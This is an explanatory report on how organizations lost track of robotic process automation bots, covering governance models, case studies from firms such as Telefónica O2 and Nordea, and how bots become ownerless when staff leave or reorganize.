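# How Organizations Lost Oversight of Robotic Process Automation, and What This Suggests About AI Agents

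## What software bots are and what overseeing them involves

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that carries out rule-based office tasks by operating other programs through their user interfaces. A bot is one RPA program for a defined task. It opens windows, reads fields, clicks buttons and types, as a clerk would. Typical tasks are data entry, reconciling accounts and copying records between systems. *Robotic process automation* (Plattfaut, Rehse and colleagues, 2024) reports that RPA became widely popular around 2015. Banks, telecoms companies, hospitals and government agencies adopted it. Many organizations later found that they could not say which bots were running, who was responsible for them or how much they saved.

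Most definitions of RPA describe only the software. Plattfaut and colleagues quote one that also includes people, from a guide by the IEEE, an engineering standards body. It ends with "human exception management". Under that definition, the bot follows preset rules and people handle whatever the rules don't cover, so an organization that deploys a bot also creates work for somebody.

### One invoice, from trigger to log entry

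An ordinary bot might enter suppliers' invoices into a company's finance system. Willcocks, Lacity and Craig (2015), in *The IT Function and Robotic Process Automation*, call this kind of work a "swivel chair" process, in which a person takes information from one system, applies rules and types the result into another.

A scheduler starts the bot on a server at six in the morning. The bot opens a shared mailbox, finds a message with an invoice attached, and copies the supplier's name, the invoice number, the order number and the amount. It then logs in to the finance system with its own user name and password. It types the order number on the search screen and reads the price the company agreed to pay on the next screen. If that price matches the invoice amount and the invoice number is new, the bot fills in the entry form, presses "save" and goes on to the next message.

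The bot works entirely in the presentation layer, the screens and fields that a user sees. It never touches the program code or the database underneath. The finance system applies the same permissions to the bot's account as to a clerk's.

If the next invoice has no order number, a case the bot's rules do not cover, the bot places it in a queue for the accounts staff and carries on. This is a business exception. If the finance system freezes halfway through an entry, that is a system exception, which also goes to a person. How much work comes back to staff depends on the process. A manager at Leeds Building Society, a British mortgage lender, told Willcocks and colleagues that bots completed 98% of first mortgage assessments but only 70% of applications concerning maturing savings accounts. For electronic identity searches, 9% of cases ended in business exceptions and 4% in system exceptions.

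A bot can also complete a case incorrectly. One panelist told Plattfaut and colleagues about a bot that copied exchange rates from a website into a company's accounting system. After the website's layout changed, the bot began entering wrong figures, and the company needed a week to find and fix the problem. The exception queue doesn't catch such errors, because it holds only the cases that the rules flag as unusual.

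The last step is the log entry, which records the time, the account, the invoice, the steps and the outcome. One person must still approve the invoice and another must pay it, because a company would not let one clerk enter, approve and pay the same bill. The Federal RPA Community of Practice, a network of staff from more than 50 US government agencies, applies that rule to bots' accounts in its *RPA Program Playbook* (2020). The playbook is the fullest official description of how bots should work in an office.

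### Attended and unattended bots

The invoice bot is unattended, which means it runs on a server, either on a schedule or when an event triggers it. A person starts an attended bot at a workstation. For example, a clerk might press a key to start a small bot that copies a single invoice from an email into the finance system.

The difference matters for oversight mainly because of the accounts the bots use. An attended bot usually works under the login of the person who starts it. This is quick and cheap, and the Federal RPA Community of Practice recommended it for pilots, but warned that an organization can hardly enforce standards on software spread across individual laptops. The borrowed login also makes the record less clear, because the finance system's own log shows the clerk's name whether the clerk or the bot did the typing.

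An unattended bot needs its own identity, but systems made for employees cannot always accommodate one. Some internal systems require a Social Security number for every new user, so the community suggested reserving a range of mock numbers for bots. It also recommended giving bots names that nobody could mistake for a person's and entering a human sponsor or custodian in the supervisor field.

The process owner is the manager responsible for the business task, in this case the head of accounts payable. The bot custodian is the employee assigned to run the bot and monitor its work. The community wanted the custodian to be someone other than the process owner or the developer, so that nobody could both run a bot and rewrite it. This arrangement requires at least two people, even for a small bot.

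### Lightweight IT

The usual way to connect two systems is an application programming interface (API), a channel through which programs exchange data directly. APIs are more stable than bots, but many older systems lack them, and Plattfaut and colleagues point out that building on them costs more and requires IT specialists. A bot needs only a system's existing screens, and office staff can learn in a few weeks to build one by dragging and linking icons on a diagram. This made it worthwhile to automate jobs too small to justify a software project.

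Telefónica O2, a British mobile phone operator, compared the two routes. Lacity, Willcocks and Craig (2015), in *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2*, report that one team automated two processes with RPA in two weeks, and another automated two similar ones in three weeks with the company's existing workflow software. For ten processes, the company projected that RPA would pay for itself in ten months and the workflow software in up to three years. Over three years, it expected a net gain of nearly £1 million from RPA and none from the workflow software. These financial figures are projections, and Blue Prism, the vendor whose RPA software the company chose, was the launch sponsor of the research. The gap arose because the workflow software needed IT developers, while the back office could build bots with people it already employed.

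Bendik Bygstad, a Norwegian information systems researcher, coined the term "lightweight IT" for technology that is cheap, close to the user's immediate needs, and often deployed without the IT department. Heavyweight IT is the central systems and databases that the department runs. Bygstad and Iden's *A Governance Model for Managing Lightweight IT* counts RPA as an example of lightweight IT, and contrasts heavyweight developers, who care about standards, quality and security, with lightweight developers, who care about innovation and experiment. RPA therefore allowed companies to leave out the people most used to controlling software.

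Willcocks and colleagues saw the risk and amended Bygstad's definition so that technology counts as lightweight IT only if it is also consistent with the organization's IT governance, security and architecture. Otherwise it is "shadow IT", which staff run without the IT department's approval. The amendment is sensible advice, but it requires somebody to check each bot against those conditions. In two of their own cases, Telefónica O2 and a large utility, RPA began outside the IT department, which didn't notice it until someone raised the alarm.

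Other organizations left IT out on purpose. Osmundsen, Iden and Bygstad interviewed staff at a Norwegian bank, a government service center and an energy company, all of which had placed RPA in business units, for *Organizing Robotic Process Automation*. An interviewee at the energy company feared that too many separate solutions would turn into "spaghetti" that people could easily lose track of. Something similar had happened around 2000, when office staff built critical tools in Excel and Access and companies later paid large sums to find them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Five Robotic Process Automation Risks to Avoid*. People also came to disagree about whether a central team or the departments should govern bots.

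### From macros to a government program

RPA developed from macros, which replay a series of commands, and screen scrapers, which copy data off a display. Banks were writing programs to capture prices from financial data services in the early 1980s, according to TechTarget's *The evolution of RPA, from macros to process transformation*. The name dates from 2012, when the industry analyst Phil Fersht wrote of "robotic automation". Later that year Pat Geary, Blue Prism's marketing chief, added the word "process".

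By then some companies had been running bots for years. Edison Group's *Executive interview* lists Barclays, the Co-operative Banking Group and the energy supplier RWE npower among the firms Blue Prism worked with to develop its product before 2012. Telefónica O2 ran its trial in 2010 on two simple tasks, moving a customer's number to a new SIM card and applying credits to accounts. The bot worked so fast that the company's fraud and security team went looking for an intruder and traced the activity to Wayne Butterfield, the head of back office services, who was nearly fired. By April 2015 the company had more than 160 "robots" handling between 400,000 and 500,000 transactions a month. Three trained staff members had built the automations.

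Leslie Willcocks told Outsourcing Journal, in *The IT Function and RPA*, that take-up of robotic process automation (RPA) had been surprisingly low before it accelerated through 2016. Information Age reported in *Blue Prism's executive chairman discusses the rise of RPA* that Blue Prism, an RPA vendor, had 60 employees when it listed on the stock market in 2016 and more than 1,000 by 2020.

In the US government, the push to automate came from Mick Mulvaney, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In memorandum M-18-23, *Shifting From Low-Value to High-Value Work* (2018), he told the 24 largest agencies to cut needless compliance work and administrative costs, and listed RPA as one way to do so. Agencies were to send updates twice a year, preferably measured in staff hours shifted to more valuable work, but they could instead report cost savings or the number of pages of reporting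 eliminated. An agency could therefore meet the request without counting its bots. In the same memorandum, Mulvaney separately announced that OMB had removed more than 100 pages of guidance on internal control over financial reporting.

By January 2020, the Federal RPA Community of Practice counted roughly 25 federal organizations with pilots or a few bots, about ten more with at least five bots, and another five with 20 or more. It calculated that saving every civilian employee 20 hours a year would be worth about $3 billion, while existing programs had reached about five hours. Private companies were not much further along. Fersht told TechTarget that only about 13% had achieved significant scale. So most organizations had to learn to oversee bots while they still had few of them.

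### Five oversight tasks

Overseeing bots involves knowing which ones exist, naming someone responsible for each, monitoring what they do, controlling changes, and retiring them and revoking their access at the same time.

To know which bots exist, an organization needs a list and an agreed definition of what counts as one bot. Telefónica O2's 160 "robots" were software licenses, and they served 15 core processes, so the number of bots depended on what one counted. The Federal RPA Community of Practice recommended a repository listing every automation, its credentials, the applications it uses and its department. Without such a repository, the security team in Butterfield's trial noticed the bot quickly but took it for an intruder.

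Identifying who is responsible for a bot means linking it to a process owner and a custodian who still work at the organization and know they have those roles. The name on the original approval form may be years out of date.

To monitor a bot, someone has to read its log, follow up on exceptions and occasionally compare finished entries with the source documents. Only this last check would have caught the wrong exchange rates. Organizations tend to budget too little for monitoring. The RPA project manager at the Norwegian bank told Osmundsen and colleagues that the bots needed more monitoring and maintenance than the team had expected a year earlier.

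A bot can be affected by changes to the bot itself or to the software it uses. To control changes made by the bot's developers, the community advised separate environments for building, testing and live use, with developers denied access to the live one. Changes to the other software are harder to guard against. Any update to the finance system can move a field that the bot relies on, and the people who make the update may not know the bot exists.

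Retiring a bot also takes two steps. Turning off the schedule stops the invoice bot, but its account keeps its rights in the finance system until someone removes them. A departing employee's last payday prompts the personnel office to act, but no such date exists for a bot. OMB memorandum M-19-17, which the community quotes, told agencies to establish ways to "revoke, and destroy" the credentials of automated tools.

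Beyond such general rules on digital identities, much of this was only advice. The community said its playbook was neither official policy nor a mandate. On its maturity scale, formal security and privacy policies first appear at the second level, when a program already has five to 20 bots in use.

### Three forms of oversight decay

Oversight decay is the widening gap between the oversight an organization says it has over its automation and the oversight it carries out. Suppose the rules for the invoice bot require its custodian to review the log every Friday, but two years later an auditor finds that nobody does. This could have happened in three ways.

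| Form | Did the reviews ever take place? | Is the rule still in force? |
|---|---|---|
| Never put into practice | No | Yes |
| Lapsed | Yes, for a time | Yes |
| Formally withdrawn | Usually | No |

If a control was never put into practice, it has not decayed in the strict sense, because the gap has existed since the rule took effect. From outside it looks the same as a lapse, since either way there is a written rule and no reviews. Only dated records, such as old sign-offs or the custodian's notes from the first months, can show whether reviews ever took place. The remedy depends on which happened. If reviews lapsed, the question is what changed, perhaps a resignation or a heavier workload. If they never began, it is more likely that nobody was assigned the job or that the rule was unworkable. The danger still grows with time, because every new bot adds to the number that run unwatched.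 *Governing Robotic Process Automation in the Public Sector* (Güner, Han and Juell-Skielse, 2026) describes this wider problem as adoption that outpaces the development of control mechanisms.

Formal withdrawal is harder to classify, because deleting a rule also removes the gap between rule and practice for that control. It still counts as a loss of oversight when the organization keeps assuring its managers or auditors that its bots are under control, because that assurance now rests on one fewer check. One form of lost oversight can also follow another. The General Services Administration, a US agency, never carried out some of its monitoring rules and then deleted them.

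Withdrawing oversight can be reasonable. Telefónica O2 dropped two checks while streamlining its back office. It stopped verifying that orders had gone out because the order process had become 99.99% accurate. It also stopped verifying that staff had lifted a block on a customer's account after a SIM swap because, as Lacity and colleagues tell it, the company had automated that step. Automation alone is a weaker reason than a measured error rate, since an automated step that has always worked can fail when a screen changes.

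## How bot building spread from central teams to departments

A central team that builds bots for the whole company might have made the invoice bot at the request of accounts payable, or someone in accounts payable might have taken a short course and built it themselves. Employees outside the IT department who build automations are usually called citizen developers. The central team learns of a citizen developer's bot only if someone reports it or the company has another way of finding out, such as control over software licenses.

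In most of the organizations that researchers have described in detail, departments built the first bots and a central team formed afterward. Some of those central teams then left bot building to the departments, or planned to hand it back to them.

### Who decides under each model

Güner and colleagues take three models from older research on IT governance. In centralized governance, either the IT department or a center of excellence (CoE) makes the decisions about bots. A CoE is a central team that sets automation standards and often builds or approves bots. In decentralized governance, the departments decide for themselves. In federated governance, departments build and maintain their own bots under central standards. For the invoice bot, the decisions would be divided roughly as follows.

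| Decision | Centralized | Decentralized | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start it? | Accounts payable proposes it and the central unit decides | Accounts payable | Accounts payable, sometimes within central priorities |
| Who builds it? | Central developers | Accounts payable's own staff | Accounts payable's own staff, with central tools and standards |
| Who approves it for live use? | The central unit | The head of accounts payable | Often the central unit |
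| Who changes it later? | Central developers | Accounts payable's own staff | Accounts payable's own staff, subject to central checks |

Osmundsen and colleagues summarize a common central design described in earlier research by Lacity and Willcocks. Local teams suggest tasks, and the center of excellence (CoE) assesses them and chooses among them with the business units. The center's developers build the bot, and its control team runs the bot and deals with deviations. If the bot needs a change, the control team asks the developers to make it. Because the center builds and runs the bots, it ends up with a list of them without having to ask anyone.

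A company can have a CoE under any of the three models. *Steering the Robots* (Borghoff and Plattfaut, 2022) found that a CoE mainly coordinates when departments make the decisions, while in a centralized company it also has strong authority to decide. So two banks might both have a CoE, but only one might have anyone who can stop a bot from going live.

### Help and control as separate choices

Bygstad and Iden replaced the single scale from central to local with two dimensions. "Resourcing" is the help an organization gives to people who build lightweight IT, such as training, money or access to data in the central systems. "Securing" is the control it exercises over them, such as formal requests, limits on which software they may use, and rules on who decides.

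In the laissez-faire model, departments get little help and are subject to little control. They and their vendors quickly develop what they like, but the results are often hard to extend to other departments and weak on security and privacy. Central control combines tight control with little help. IT managers rank every proposal by standard criteria, which keeps systems secure and well integrated but costs a lot and leaves little room for new ideas. The bimodal model combines tight control with plenty of help. Business units develop solutions through a separate process, and the central IT department's rules apply once those solutions go live. The IT department's capacity limits how much the business units can do, and the two groups may come into conflict. In the platform model, the IT department opens its systems to outside developers, as Apple and Google do with their app stores. Bygstad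 and Iden place this model in the low-control half of their diagram, which is a little odd because they also expect the platform's owner to certify each solution.

The two dimensions distinguish between cases that are all called "decentralized." A company that trains hundreds of employees to build bots and one that merely fails to stop employees from building them are both decentralized, but the first at least knows which employees it trained.

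Bygstad and Iden based the framework on strategies that Alavi, Nelson and Weiss had proposed in 1987 for the arrival of personal computers in offices, rather than on studies of bots. They tried it on four cases from Norwegian health care, taken from a project with more than 100 interviews. The case closest to lost oversight is St. Hanshaugen, a district of Oslo. Managers of home-based care there worked with a vendor on a tablet system that linked nurses to elderly residents, and the city's central IT department did not know about it. The developers improvised and gave little attention to security or privacy. When other districts wanted the same system, pressure grew for a more orderly approach. Bygstad and Iden suggest that an organization could follow this sequence deliberately, first letting people experiment freely, then moving the results onto a platform, and eventually bringing the most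 useful ones under central IT.

Borghoff and Plattfaut looked for the conditions that push an organization toward one model or another, and identified six. Güner and colleagues set them out in this way:

| Factor | Pushes toward central governance | Pushes toward the departments |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads the work | IT department | Business units |
| A unit's experience with automation | Little | Much |
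| Systems the bots use | Complex | Simple |
| Differences between units | (Large differences favor a federated model) | Small |
| Priority | Security | Innovation |
| Geographic scale | Global | Local |

The second factor is hard to reconcile with Bygstad and Iden's sequence. Bygstad and Iden would loosen control first and tighten it later, whereas Borghoff and Plattfaut would start an inexperienced unit under central guidance and give it more freedom as it learns. The two approaches don't strictly contradict each other, because one concerns the growth of a technology across an organization and the other concerns the skill of a single unit, but they lead to different advice for a beginner. Several of the organizations below loosened control first, so the least experienced people built bots while supervision was lightest.

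### An energy company trains 350 employees

The clearest case of citizen development is the international energy company that Osmundsen and colleagues studied. It began experimenting with RPA in late 2016 and launched a formal program in spring 2017. The company chose to teach employees in the business units to analyze tasks and build bots themselves rather than have a central RPA team. A few people coordinated the work and controlled the software licenses. By May 2018, about 350 employees had taken the foundation course.

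Building their own bots let departments get around the IT department's backlog. Staff could now fix small annoyances that they had reported for years but that IT had considered too expensive or not important enough to fix. They also argued that they were better placed to look after the bots. One of them told the researchers that IT might notice that something had gone wrong with a bot, but "only the business can tell what is wrong."

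The drawbacks appeared mainly in how departments chose their projects. They tended to pick small, easy jobs that gave quick results, and sometimes spent a long time on one before anybody stopped it. Many people built bots on top of their ordinary work, which occasionally suffered. Across the three organizations studied, business units also automated parts of a process without consulting the manager responsible for the whole process. This is more worrying than a bot missing from a central list, because even that manager might not have known that a bot was doing some of the work.

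In January 2018 the company created a central team after all, with five full-time employees. Line employees kept building the bots with the new team's support, so the company now had something like a federated model. Osmundsen and colleagues do not connect the decision to any accident or missing bot. The company had just reached its target of 50 bots, which it estimated were saving 1,200 working hours a month, and its goal for 2018 was to automate 200,000 hours, about 14 times that rate. A program growing that fast would need more coordination regardless of any earlier problems.

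The company evidently had not yet lost track of its bots, since it knew it had reached 50. The interviewee's remark about "spaghetti" was a plausible warning about the future.

### Nordea absorbs its satellite teams

Nordea, a Nordic bank with more than 30,000 employees, centralized RPA further. Digital Workforce (2019), an RPA services firm, had worked with the bank on its bots since 2015. In SSON's *Why is Robotics so in Favor?*, Tuomo Sievilä, who led RPA in the retail bank, said that retail had been the first business area with its own RPA initiative and that Nordea was trying to turn RPA into a service for every area.

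Meanwhile, other areas had started on their own. According to Nordea's *More time for the human touch thanks to robotics*, the Transaction Banking unit began exploring bots at the start of 2017 and set up a "satellite" team to learn the technology in-house. The unit gained people who could judge whether a task suited a bot, and it automated product administration, statistics and updates to customer information. A business analyst gave the example of changing a product's price in 5,000 places. As colleagues saw what the bots could do, they suggested more tasks.

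Nordea created its Robotics Centre of Excellence in response to the initiatives that different units had started. The center absorbed the Transaction Banking team and the other teams, and took responsibility for developing and managing bots throughout the bank. It grew to almost 100 employees, and the bots handled about five million cases a year.

Nordea says it made the change to share knowledge and create a common governance model. Its article does not mention bots that nobody could find, but it was written to promote the bank's services and would probably have left them out. At most, one can infer that several units were running bots without common rules and that head office had noticed.

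*Governance models for robotic process automation* (Kedziora and Penttinen, 2020) is a teaching case based on Nordea's experience. It opens with a meeting between the bank's group head of robotics, head of RPA operations and acting head of robotics execution. By then Nordea used bots to process transactions, produce internal and external reports, and handle end users' queries under European data protection law. Students compare how pure and hybrid governance models would affect development, maintenance and infrastructure. The case shows what a large bank had to decide, but it was written for classroom discussion and does not test whether Nordea's oversight improved after the center took over.

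### Two Swedish universities move toward the center

Güner and colleagues studied the same kind of move on a much smaller scale, at two Swedish public universities they call Alpha and Delta. They held nine interviews between November 2023 and April 2024 with university staff and a consultant who worked with them, and also read project documents and annual reports.

Alpha, a university with 1,700 staff, started an RPA pilot in June 2022. The project manager described the strategy as letting anyone have a bot, "but you have to do it yourself." Librarians and finance staff took the training, and some became developers. The IT department had little part in the pilot. The university wanted to learn about RPA as well as use it, and the pilot left it with six automated processes and employees who could build bots.

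As the pilot ended, Alpha planned to move RPA into a CoE in the finance department. A finance officer who had learned to build bots said the university needed a central group to decide what would be best for the whole institution. The project manager linked the move to the end of the project, when RPA would become part of ordinary business. Neither described a bot that had gone missing or done damage, and Alpha had only six processes to keep track of.

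Delta, with 700 staff, began a small project in January 2020 with help from consultants, as its finance manager was interested in automation. The first bots went live by mid-2021, and the university formed its CoE alongside them. It eventually automated 25 processes in finance, personnel, the library and student services, and involved students in building the bots. Güner and colleagues treat the two universities as a single case that moved from free experimentation to central coordination, but the interviewees who describe the free phase all come from Alpha, and Delta had a center almost from the beginning.

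Under the central arrangement, a coordinator assesses proposed tasks with the department concerned, controllers monitor the bots and handle exceptions, and a technical coordinator checks what the bots may access. A steering group sets priorities and the budget. A written management model covers how staff select, build, test and change bots. In the longer term, the universities want to decentralize again, with departments doing more of the development and maintenance themselves, but this time under the center's standards.

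### An ICT company splits the work between hub and spokes

*Managing Robotic Process Automation* (Kämäräinen, 2018), a master's thesis at Aalto University in Finland, examined a multinational information and communications technology company that already had such a federated model. Kämäräinen interviewed eight of the company's RPA specialists and managers and read material on its intranet.

Individual employees introduced the first bots to make their daily work easier. The practice then spread through the Finnish business, which in 2017 exceeded a savings target in the millions. After that, the group extended RPA to its other countries and divided the work between a central "hub" and national "spokes." The hub ran the shared software platform, managed licenses and vendors, and set development guidelines. Each spoke chose which tasks to automate in its country and built the bots. The business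 segment that ordered a bot owned it, but only the hub could put it into live use.

The spokes still chose what to automate, which everyone seems to have considered right, since the group did not know enough about each country's processes to choose well. The spokes no longer had to maintain a platform or negotiate with its vendor, and developers in different countries could compare methods. The expected reuse of components mostly did not happen. One interviewee knew of only one component that another country had been able to use, because the countries' IT systems differed so much.

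Oversight suffered because the hub and the spokes each lacked information the other had. The hub could monitor whether a bot was running, but did not know the local systems well enough to change the bot's components by itself. The spokes knew the systems but could not see which server or robot the hub would schedule for a task, so their developers designed every automation to run on any of them and requested user IDs for all the robots. This solved the scheduling problem, but it probably also meant that more accounts had access to each system than any one task needed, and that an auditor would have had more trouble telling from an account name which task had made an entry.

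According to one manager, the hub and the spoke had tried about 20 times to hold a technical meeting and succeeded twice. The hub sometimes spent five weeks repeating tests that the spoke had already run on a bot. Earlier, some tasks had been left undone because the roles of the hub and local IT were unclear. The company also still needed a clearer map of which bots used which systems, and one interviewee expected it to need more people in control roles as the number of bots grew.

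Some interviewees wanted less central control. They suggested the right to test bots in the hub's environment and a separate setup for each country, so that a change in one country would not require tests in all of them. Some also wanted the hub to have more staff. The group-level program manager opposed wider access to live systems, and reported that experienced IT managers would allow only administrators in, because "sooner or later someone makes a big mistake." Six of the eight interviewees belonged to a spoke, so the interviews covered complaints about the hub more fully than the hub's reasons. Still, details such as the duplicated tests are specific enough to take seriously.

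### A Turkish municipality that was central from the start

The other case in the study by Güner and colleagues is a metropolitan municipality in Turkey, with around 12,000 staff and more than five million residents. Its IT department started the RPA program at the end of 2019 and kept control of it. The chief information officer had to approve every new bot. Employees could suggest tasks, including at hackathons, but IT set the criteria for choosing among them. After a trial in the personnel department, the municipality automated eight processes, several of which used the websites of national government agencies. Güner and colleagues held seven interviews there between August 2021 and April 2024, with five employees and a manager from the company that supplied the RPA service.

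Departments got their bots, along with basic training and regular meetings with IT. They had little say in development and shared little knowledge with one another. In return, IT knew which bots it had approved, followed documented procedures for testing and changes, and monitored the bots continuously. Nothing in the study suggests that IT lost track of any of them.

The municipality's weakness was its dependence on the vendor. It lacked people with the skills to develop bots, so it relied on the vendor for development as well as for performance figures and reports. An IT department in this position can have a full list of its bots and still need a contractor to explain how one of them works. When a ministry redesigned a web page, the municipality struggled to adapt its bots quickly without outside help.

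The people in charge also expected to run short of staff, even while all the work was still centralized. An IT specialist who managed the project told the researchers that IT staff were doing everything themselves, but that this would be impossible with ten robots or two orchestrators, the programs that schedule and control them. The municipality planned a dedicated automation unit within IT, partly to reduce its dependence on the vendor.

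### Whether decentralization causes oversight to decay

One argument against decentralization is that a central team that builds every bot knows what it has built, whereas departments have to report theirs, and busy people often don't. The energy company, Nordea and Alpha all moved some authority toward the center as their programs grew, as one would expect if letting departments build bots had made the bots harder to oversee.

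Growth alone could produce the same pattern, because more bots need more coordination wherever people build them. The Turkish municipality expected strain even without decentralizing. The Norwegian bank underestimated how much monitoring its bots would need, even though it had kept them all in a single team within its process optimization department.

The bank's history also raises the possibility that weak central IT leads to both decentralized building and poor oversight, without the first causing the second. The bank turned to RPA partly because its IT department had failed to renew its business processes. IT staff regarded bots as "a poor man's integration tool," and a member of the RPA team believed that IT would have banned them if it could. When an IT department is overstretched or hostile, business units have a reason to build their own bots, and the people best able to check those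 bots have little wish to do so.

"Decay" is also the wrong word for some of these cases, because neither Alpha nor the energy company had promised central control and then let it lapse. Alpha told its staff openly that they were on their own, and the energy company deliberately did without a central team. When they later moved toward central oversight, they added controls that had not existed before.

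None of these studies measured lost oversight. To do that, researchers would have to sample bots from comparable organizations under each model and check whether every bot had a current custodian, when someone last read its log, and whether its access still matched its task. Repeating the check a year or two later would show whether oversight had declined. Güner and colleagues describe how people divided authority, but say they did not set out to compare their cases systematically. Comparing the two cases would also be hard to interpret, because the Turkish bots used outside systems and the Swedish ones did not. Rieger, Vollenberg and Plattfaut (2025), in *Context Factors for Governance of Lightweight IT*, report that hybrid and federated models often emerge as effective responses, but their evidence is a literature review and expert interviews, so "effective" reflects professional judgment.

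When departments build their own bots, the central team has more trouble knowing which bots exist, unless it controls the licenses or keeps a register that people actually use. But monitoring can become easier, because someone who does the work is more likely to notice a wrong entry than a technician who sees only that the bot finished its run. This advantage lasts only while the person who understands the bot stays in the department and has time to look after it.

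## How bots lost their owners

A bot can keep running after the people who set it up have left the company. The invoice bot will go on entering invoices as long as its schedule, its account and the finance system's screens stay the same.

Ownership drift occurs when the people recorded as responsible for a bot gradually cease to be the people who can and do take responsibility for it. This can happen without anyone resigning. If the head of accounts payable moves to treasury, for example, the register still names a current employee, but that employee no longer runs the process. A bot is orphaned when it still runs, or still has access to systems, but no current employee answers for it.

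### Five parties to one bot

Several people share responsibility for the invoice bot from its first day, and each can reasonably think that someone else is in charge.

| Who | Part in the invoice bot | Why they might leave the rest to others |
|---|---|---|
| Process owner | Answers for the handling of invoices | The bot is software, and software is the developer's job |
| Developer | Built and tested it | It passed its tests and the department accepted it |
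| Custodian | Runs it and watches its work | Other people set its rules and can change them |
| IT staff of the finance system | Decide what it may do in that system | It is one user among hundreds |
| Identity team | Issues its account | A manager approved the request, so a manager must want the account |

In *Robotic Process Automation (RPA) Security* (2023), the General Services Administration (GSA) divides the work further, into eleven roles, three of which have "owner" in the title. The process owner is responsible for the bot on the business side, the project owner is accountable for the automation and oversees the team that builds it, and a system owner approves the bot's access to a particular system. The guide provides a custodian only for attended bots. For unattended bots, administrators look after the platform and help with troubleshooting, but no single role covers the daily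 running of a particular bot.

Dividing duties leaves gaps in oversight, even though it is a sensible safeguard. A 2020 revision of the guide let "simple" bots use a system without its owner's approval, so the owner might not know about them. *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), an audit by the agency's inspector general, found another gap. The agency's policy required the RPA program's managers to make sure that other systems' security plans covered bots, but the program's own security officials told the auditors that this was beyond the program's responsibilities, resources and authority.

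Two consultants describe a more open dispute over ownership in McKinsey's *To succeed with bots, humans need to play a bigger role*. The automation team believes it owns the bot because it configured the bot and will maintain it. The business unit regards the bot as its own resource and wants to decide how it operates. The consultants blame this confusion for delays and underperforming bots.

A bot that both sides want can still end up with no owner, because they are claiming the right to make decisions about it without settling who reads its log every week. Both sides also avoid responsibility at times. McKinsey reports that automation teams in a hurry to launch bots sometimes neglect maintenance, and that business managers don't sign off on bots that give poor results. A bot that both sides claimed when it was new and working may therefore have no owner once it is old and needs repairs.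 The article is based on consulting experience and gives no figures for how often this happens.

Other evidence supports this but is fairly thin. The US tax agency already had bots when the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), in the audit *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020), told the agency's chief information officer to finalize a governance structure that included both technology and business staff. For *Balancing Business, IT, and Human Capital* (2025), Brás, Pereira and colleagues interviewed 31 people, some of them unfamiliar with RPA. One interviewee said that when responsibilities are unclear, "people step on each other's toes," so unclear roles can also lead too many people to intervene.

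### How a bot becomes an orphan

The invoice bot could lose its owners in four steps. The sequence is a composite, because nobody seems to have followed a single bot through all four.

First, the builder leaves. The bot keeps working and the head of accounts payable still knows it exists, so nothing looks wrong. But no one left knows why the bot follows the rules it does, for instance why it skips one supplier's invoices at the end of the quarter. If a contractor built the bot, this happens as soon as the contract ends. McKinsey found that companies often hire outside firms to build bots quickly, without involving the employees who will maintain them. Those employees then don't know the code, the process design or the assumptions well enough to maintain the bots.

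Next, the company reorganizes. Accounts payable becomes part of a shared service center, whose manager takes over dozens of processes and may not learn that a bot performs part of one of them. Someone should formally hand over the bot, but organizations may have no procedure for this. Hajjar and Clapman's *Managing Bots* lists the transfer of ownership among the questions that companies adopting RPA need to answer.

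The two consultants also point out that a new owner's access may conflict with the bot's. If a manager approves invoices, giving that manager control of the bot that enters them would break the rule that different people must do the two jobs. The same problem arises when one person inherits two bots whose combined access no single clerk would be allowed to have. When Hajjar and Clapman wrote, most identity software could not detect such conflicts, so a company might give a bot to the obvious successor without noticing that this person should not control it.

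Meanwhile, the documentation goes out of date. The design document shows screens that the finance system no longer has, and the bot's warning emails go to people who have left. At the property firm Avison Young, the "bot owner" draws up the list of people who receive a bot's emails and obtains the bot's system accounts, according to the firm's *RPA Governance Project LifeCycle*. Even with duties assigned this clearly, nobody has the job of correcting the list if the bot owner leaves without a successor. By this time, the clerks may also have forgotten how to do the work by hand.

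Finally, an administrator reviewing the finance system's accounts finds one that belongs to no employee and logs in every morning at six. Disabling it might have no effect, or it might stop the company from processing its suppliers' invoices. The administrator leaves the account active because that causes no problems that day, while disabling it by mistake would bring complaints within hours.

Some security practices make it harder to decide whether to disable the account of a bot that has no owner. GSA lets several unattended bots share an account if they need the same permissions, unless those permissions exceed a standard user's. Disabling a shared account could stop bots that do have owners. The agency also uses software that changes the bots' passwords automatically. This protects the passwords, but it removes one of the few occasions when someone would have had to deal with the account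 and might have asked what it was for.

Some ownerless bots stop working. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* warns that a flow (an automation in Microsoft's Power Automate) without a valid owner can fail if it connects to other systems through the departed person's account. Articles sometimes use "zombie bots" to mean bots that have stopped. DZone's *Zombie Bots Are Killing RPA ROI* describes bots at a standstill and process owners facing a growing backlog. This is expensive, but the backlog at least shows someone that the bot exists, whereas an unattended bot with its own account gives no such signal.

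### Why personnel systems miss the bot

When an employee resigns, the personnel office records their last day, and identity software uses that record to close their accounts. The Federal CISO Council's *Identity Lifecycle Management Playbook* (2026), written for US agencies, says the personnel system should be the "sole driver" of creating and ending identities. It also recommends a master record that links each person to all of their accounts, so that the software can revoke access within minutes of a departure.

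A bot has no employment record, so the personnel office's actions don't affect it unless someone has linked its account to a responsible person. Without that link, a company could close all of a clerk's accounts on their last day, and the invoice bot the clerk built would still log in the next morning.

The playbook defines an orphan account as one that remains active without a link to a valid, current identity, and it tells agencies to give bots a separate lifecycle. But it describes the human lifecycle stage by stage and the bot lifecycle in only a few lines. It also recommends automatically removing accounts that have no link to an active record. An agency that did this before creating records for its bots could shut down working bots along with the abandoned ones.

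Attended bots are easier to catch if they use the login of the person who runs them, because they lose access when that person does. HUD OIG's *HUD’s Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023), an evaluation of the US housing department, recommended procedures to ensure that attended bots use that login. The department may still want the bot after the employee loses access, and Automation Anywhere's *Recover bots and files* explains how an administrator can move a deleted user's bots to another employee.

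Shared logins make it harder to tie an account to one person. Writing for ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, internal controls manager Poonam Gupta ranks generic usernames and shared bot passwords among the most common pitfalls. An employee who knows a shared bot password can still use it after leaving, even if the personnel system has closed every account in that employee's name.

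One remedy is to name a responsible person in the bot's identity record. GSA's *Digital Worker Identity Playbook* (2025) recommends fields for a sponsor, who is responsible for compliance, and a custodian, who manages daily operation. Both fields hold a full name as text, which doesn't change when the person leaves. The playbook therefore relies on the sponsor and custodian to confirm their responsibility every year, or every six months where an error could do critical damage.

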